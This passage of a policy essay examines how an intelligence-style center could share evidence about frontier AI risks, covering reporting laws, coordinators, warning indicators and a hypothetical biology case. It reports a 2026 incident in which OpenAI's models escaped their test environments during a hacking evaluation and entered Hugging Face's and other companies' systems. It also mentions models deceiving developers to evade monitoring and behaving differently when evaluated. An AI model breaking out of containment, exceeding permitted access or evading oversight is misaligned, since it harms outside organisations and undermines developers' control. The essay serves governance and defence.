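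| Coordinator | The parties must obey the coordinator or want something from it | Partly, and most clearly for theft |
| Analysts from several agencies with access to each other's files | The files have names, numbers or dates in common | Inside government, yes; company records only if they include identifiers |
| Sanitised reports | A report is still useful without its source | Often, and the reader can sometimes check it |
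| Local centers | Local people notice things that nobody else can | Rarely for collection, more often for delivery |
| Watchlists | A lasting identity and a place to check it | Partly for misuse and theft, but not for a model's abilities or behaviour |

### What reporting laws cover

A mandate to share information works only on those legally bound by it. The Director of National Intelligence has a right to see federal intelligence, but that right probably does not extend to companies. For AI developers, the nearest equivalent is state law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, covers the three states with incident-reporting laws for frontier AI: California, New York and Illinois. California's law, SB 53, gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's attorney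 general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

The deadlines are short, but the list of reportable incidents is narrow. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) explains that the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's weights, the developer might have nothing to report under that clause until somebody was hurt. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring. The developer must report this if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. New York uses the same definition. The European Union's AI Act sets deadlines of two to 15 days, but it too mainly covers harm that has already occurred,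 when it is too late for a warning.

An incident in July 2026 tested these laws. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was evaluating their hacking abilities. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to 11 July. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and counted more than 17,000 automated actions. On 21 July OpenAI said its models were responsible.

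Each company had seen part of the same event, and OpenAI probably did not have to tell any government about its part. LawAI found it "far from clear" that the breach was reportable under any of the three state laws. California's emergency office told the news site Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The National (2026) asked whether federal agencies had been told and got no answer, though Hugging Face said it had contacted law enforcement.

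In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) call the likely result "governance by streetlight", in which officials deal with whatever they happen to notice. They argue that after the June dispute, a developer that found a dangerous biological ability in its next model might hesitate to tell the government unless it had to.

### What a coordinator could offer

A coordinator for AI would have even less power over companies than the Director of National Intelligence has over other agencies, so companies would cooperate only if it offered something they wanted. President Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" does not yet have much to offer. It will "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI firms, critical infrastructure and civil society groups, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). Trump did not say what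 powers it would have, according to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026).

AI developers and government agencies both want to stop spies. In December 2026 the NSA said it was working with AI companies against foreign intelligence services that were targeting "their models, research, and people" (Lotz, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, 2026). The interests of developers and agencies differ when the evidence concerns the developer's own product, because a developer that reports a weak safeguard may lose the right to sell the model. A voluntary coordinator will therefore probably hear more about theft than about dangerous capabilities or models that evade control, and a lack of reports on those subjects would not show that the problems were absent.

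*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a coordinator for models that companies use internally. "Finders", such as company testers and outside researchers, would send it structured reports. The coordinator would rate how serious each report was and pass it to a working group of "defenders" for that kind of threat, which would have a response plan ready. Mehta suggests that in the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security could receive the reports and CAISI could handle the technical evaluation, but acknowledges that neither can require companies to report.

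The bureau is an awkward choice because it administers export controls, which the government used against Anthropic in June. Aviation has a better arrangement. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, so pilots can report mistakes without going to the regulator. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes up the argument that AI reporting should follow aviation in separating reports from legal liability and using independent investigators.

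Confidentiality would be harder to provide for AI than for aviation, where thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake. There are only a few frontier AI developers, so specialists could often guess which one had sent an anonymous report. A promise not to punish the company would therefore matter more than hiding its name.

### Analysts and company records

An AI center could let analysts search federal files and CAISI's test results together, as the NCTC does with terrorism reports. Company records would be harder to search this way. Hersman would keep identifiable user logs out of her center, which would protect customers but leave analysts without the email address or payment card that might connect an account to a name in a CIA cable. Analysts could compare only patterns, such as the subjects users ask about, and many innocent researchers would fit the same patterns.

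Removing names does not fully protect customers, because attackers can sometimes recover sensitive details from the remaining data, as Sidhu and colleagues note. As a compromise, the developer could send the pattern first, and the identifiers only if an analyst finds a possible match and has legal authority to request them. Cryptographic methods can also compare two lists and reveal only the entries they share, but this works only if the suspect used an identifier that the agency already had.

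The evidence may also be split between the developer and other companies. When a user reaches a model through another firm's app, the developer might see the requests while the other firm knows who the customer is. A center that dealt only with frontier developers would miss the customer's identity.

### Warnings that the reader can check

A police commander who reads the lower part of a tear-line report has to take it on trust, and an analyst who doubts an informant's account of a meeting can't repeat the meeting to check it. An AI developer can often test a warning directly. If a center warns that a certain kind of request gets past safeguards, engineers can try it the same day, as Anthropic did in June when it ran the reported technique on other companies' models.

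Retesting may not reproduce the first result, because a model's answers vary between attempts and the developer may have changed the model since. Rosen and Covino warn that models increasingly show awareness of being evaluated, so a reassuring result is weaker evidence than an alarming one. Testing what a model can do also doesn't show whether anyone plans to use that capability.

Sanitising a technical finding is also different because the dangerous part of a jailbreak or a finding about weapons may be the content rather than the source. The center would have to describe the weakness in enough detail for another developer to look for it, but not so much that a leak would help an attacker. Hersman also recommends lowering the classification of some reports after a set time. That suits software flaws, which are usually safe to discuss once everyone has fixed them, but it suits biology less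 well because knowledge of how to make a pathogen more harmful stays dangerous.

Public warnings are the most heavily sanitised. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) jointly warned that frontier models would transform offensive hacking within months, according to The American Conservative's *Five Eyes Warns of AI Threat, Urges Companies to Adopt AI*. A hospital could use the warning to argue for a bigger security budget, but not to decide which system to fix first.

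### Local centers

A terrorist plotter might live anywhere, but a few companies hold most of the evidence about frontier models, so 80 local offices would collect little more of it than one would.

State governments have nonetheless started to receive some of this evidence. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) incident reports and summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are usually due every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Federal testing of internal models is voluntary and uneven, so state officials may learn things about them that federal officials do not. But state officials rely on the companies' own assessments, and they would need a federal partner to compare the summaries with secret intelligence.

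People outside the developers will also notice problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. This is a good reason to make reporting easy for customers and employees, though a single national office could take their reports just as well as local centers could. Local centers are more useful when a warning has to reach hospitals, water utilities and police, because their staff already know whom to call.

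### Lists of people and lists of signs

A watchlist works less well against someone misusing a model. That person may be able to open a new account in minutes, or switch to a model with freely downloadable weights, leaving no account to check. Lists can still help against misuse and theft, because groups often reuse payment methods and equipment, and a thief may have to apply for a job at the AI company. Each entry would need to describe the group's habits as well as name its members, and officials would have to update it often.

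When the danger is something a model can do, there is no person to list, and listing the model would not help for long because other models may soon have the same ability. Rosen and Covino propose identifiers for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) on federal networks, so that agencies can limit and record what each agent does. But an identifier is reliable only while the agent's operator is in control. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face without permission, so a list of suspect agents would probably not have included them. A list of permitted agents would have been more useful, because the models would not have been on it.

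For capabilities, a list of warning signs drawn up in advance, a method known as indicators and warning, is more useful than a watchlist. Mehta proposes one such sign, called Effective Compute-at-Risk, which multiplies three quantities:

*C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is a model's effective training compute, *A* is its autonomy and *R* is its reach into other systems. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry so far. If *A* is 0.8 and *R* is 0.05, the score is 0.04 times *C*. If the company then connects the model to enough systems to raise *R* to 0.5, the score becomes ten times higher, even though the model has not changed.

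The Hugging Face breach exposed a weakness in this kind of score. A model confined to a test environment has almost no reach, so it scores close to zero, but OpenAI's models got out of theirs. Mehta would set a small minimum for *R* for very capable models, and the breach suggests that the minimum should not be very small. Because *A* is measured against the industry leader, it stays the same if every leading model becomes more autonomous at the same rate. Mehta's system would need its other indicators, such as improvement on standard tests of agents, to detect that change.

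The speed of AI progress makes all of this harder. In May 2026 Rosen and Covino put the doubling time of model performance at about four months. At that rate, performance would double twice before a company employee who waited eight months for a security clearance could start work. Fusion centers took roughly ten years to go from the first offices to a single national platform for tips.

How early a warning must come also depends on the threat. Leicht and Phillips-Robins note that a few weeks may be enough to fix vulnerable software, while vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take much longer. A center should therefore warn about biological dangers while the evidence is still fairly weak and accept more false alarms, but it has time to check many software flaws before issuing a warning.

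### One case under three designs

In a hypothetical case, a developer's monitoring system flags six accounts whose questions about biology seem coordinated. Two weeks earlier, an intelligence agency learned that a foreign group was recruiting people with laboratory training, and the agency has one member's email address. CAISI has found that the developer's newest model helps with this kind of work more than the developer's own tests suggested. None of the three knows what the other two have found.

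| Handoff | No hub | A hub like the NCTC | A network of local centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer reports the accounts | Day 3: it closes them and calls an FBI field office | Day 3: its lawyers approve a report to the hub | Day 3: it sends a report to its state's center |
| Someone looks for related intelligence | Day 6: an agent searches FBI files and finds nothing | Day 5: an analyst finds the agency's report and asks the developer for identifiers | Day 6: analysts check other centers and alert the FBI, but can't see the agency's report |
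| Someone confirms the connection | Nobody does | Day 9: the email address matches one account | Day 20: a federal officer asks the right agency |
| CAISI's result joins the case | Day 12: CAISI tells the developer, who does not connect it with the accounts | Day 9: a CAISI detailee at the hub sees that it matters | Nobody at the centers knows about it |
| A warning goes out | None | Day 12: the agency approves a tear line | Day 23: police, hospitals and laboratory suppliers receive a bulletin |
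| Who must act | The developer | The developer on the accounts and safeguards, other developers on their own users, the FBI or CIA on the group | The FBI and local police |

Without a hub, the developer quickly closes the accounts. This is a sensible precaution, but it also alerts the group, and the members can move to another company's model. The developer doesn't know that the group has a real interest in weapons, so it has no particular reason to warn its competitors.

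The hub finds the connection because one analyst can both read the agency's report and ask the developer a follow-up question. It still takes 12 days, ten of which go to company approvals, the request for identifiers, and the agency's permission to release the warning. Agreeing in advance on what companies may send and what agencies will release would therefore save more time than hiring more analysts.

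The hub also creates a new dilemma, because its analysts may want the developer to leave the accounts open so they can learn who is using them, but every extra day gives the group more help from the model. Somebody has to decide by about day 5 whether to close the accounts. The hub could advise the developer but could not order it to keep serving a suspect.

The local network is slower because all three pieces of evidence are at the national level, and going through the state center adds a step before anyone can compare them. The network could still provide evidence the other designs would miss, such as a supplier's report of an unusual equipment order.

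A different case would change these results. If a model were evading its own developer's controls, the intelligence agency might have nothing to match, and the hub would help mainly by comparing the case with what other developers had seen. If the group had downloaded a model and run it on its own computers, a developer would have no accounts to flag. The hub could also fail as the NCTC did before Flight 253, if its managers thought the lead too minor to pursue.

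### Checks for an AI center

The failures of the earlier bodies suggest five checks that a legislator or an outside reviewer could apply to an AI center.

| Check | The earlier failure | What to ask the center for |
|---|---|---|
| Every lead has a named owner | Nobody was responsible for following Mihdhar | The owner and the latest action for a random selection of open leads |
| Every warning goes to someone with the power to act | An FBI report on the eve of January 6 went to a mailing list and did not reach the Capitol Police chief | The name of the person who could change the model, close the account or protect the target |
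| Success means better decisions | Homeland Security judged its officers partly by how many reports they filed | Decisions that changed because of a warning, and how they turned out |
| Outsiders sample the reports | Officials praised the fusion centers to Congress without mentioning a critical assessment | The published results of a yearly random sample |
| The scope is in writing | "All hazards" missions weakened the limits on whom a center could watch | The threats it covers, the data it may not collect and where it sends everything else |

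Developers also need to name people responsible for following up leads. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments, and failed to act on them. The news site CyberScoop reported that the behaviour first appeared more than two months before the Hugging Face breach. If nobody at a company is responsible for following up such signs, a government center will probably not hear about them.

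Counting changed decisions is better than counting reports, but it can also mislead. The phone call from Amazon's chief executive in June would have scored very well because it changed a major government decision within a day. Reviewers should therefore also ask, some months later, whether the decision still looks right now that people have examined the evidence. They should include cases in which a recipient rightly decided to do nothing.

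Sampling takes much less work than the Senate's two-year investigation. If about 31% of a center's reports were poor, a random sample of 100 would usually give an estimate between 22% and 40%, which is accurate enough to tell a serious problem from a minor one. The reviewers would need clearances, and the center should not choose the sample or limit the questions. OpenAI gave outside investigators access after the July breach, but Mission Local reported that the investigators agreed not to examine whether the company had acted properly on what it knew.

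A written scope should include near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of them in AI, although other high-risk industries have such systems. Including near misses would bring in many more reports, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cautions that officials must weigh the reliability of reports against the resources needed to process them. A short form for near misses and a full one for actual harm would limit the burden. The scope will become outdated, so Mehta suggests reviewing the categories at least once a year and having a faster way to add one in an emergency.

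Officials could test most of this before a real emergency. Hersman and Mehta both want exercises, and a case like the one with the six accounts would suit one. Observers could time each handoff and note whether anyone knew who had to decide whether to close the accounts.

### The lack of an AI disaster

Congress established the NCTC after 9/11 had exposed some of the gaps in information sharing. No comparable disaster has happened with AI, so a center built now might connect the wrong offices. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on assessing frontier AI risks, points out that many of the potential harms "have neither occurred nor been meaningfully imagined".

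This is a better argument for starting with something small and easy to change than for waiting. Learning from 9/11 did not prevent the next counterterrorism failure, even though the NCTC already had access to the reports it needed on Abdulmutallab. Near misses can also show which connections matter before many people are hurt.

In the Hugging Face breach, the first connection to fail was inside OpenAI, between the warning signs and the people who could have stopped the tests. The next important connection was between OpenAI and the companies its agents had entered, which Axios reported included more than Hugging Face. Nothing public suggests that secret intelligence would have helped. For models that act without permission, rules for how developers follow up on warning signs and quick contact between companies may matter more than a classified center.

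That is a lot to conclude from one case, and the public record of other cases is thin. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains that AI incident databases depend mainly on media reports and have no equivalent of aviation's investigators. A dangerous test result that a company handled quietly will not be in them. From 2027, California is due to publish anonymised yearly summaries of the incidents developers report. These should show better how common such incidents are, though they may leave out the details needed to tell who should have been talking to whom.

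### When people disagree about the evidence

Better sharing would not make everyone agree about what the evidence means. In June 2026, officials and Anthropic had begun reviewing the company's safeguards together but still disagreed about them.

Suppose two analysts are judging whether a group could use a model to build a weapon. One starts with a probability of 1% and the other with 20%. Both see a test result that they agree is ten times more likely if the group has this ability than if it does not. The first analyst's estimate rises to about 9% and the second's to about 71%. After another independent result of the same strength, they reach about 50% and 96%. They still disagree, but both now have good reason to support precautions, which was not true before they saw the evidence.

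Sharing helps much less if analysts disagree about what a test measures. More high scores on virology questions will not persuade someone who thinks that such a score is weak evidence of laboratory skill, though a different kind of test might. LawAI argues that reports of real incidents can also help settle empirical disagreements, which is probably right if the reports are detailed enough.

People can agree on every fact in a detailed incident report and still disagree about what to do first. OpenAI concluded that the July breach was as much a failure of alignment (the effort to make models act as their developers intend) as of security. A security specialist might respond by building stronger test environments, while an alignment researcher might want to change how the company trains its models.

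Some disagreements are about how much risk to accept in return for a model's benefits. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) argues that democratic government should make that choice, informed by technical evaluators. A center could help by recording where its experts disagree and what evidence would change their minds. An official would often have to decide before that evidence arrived, and the law would need to specify which one.
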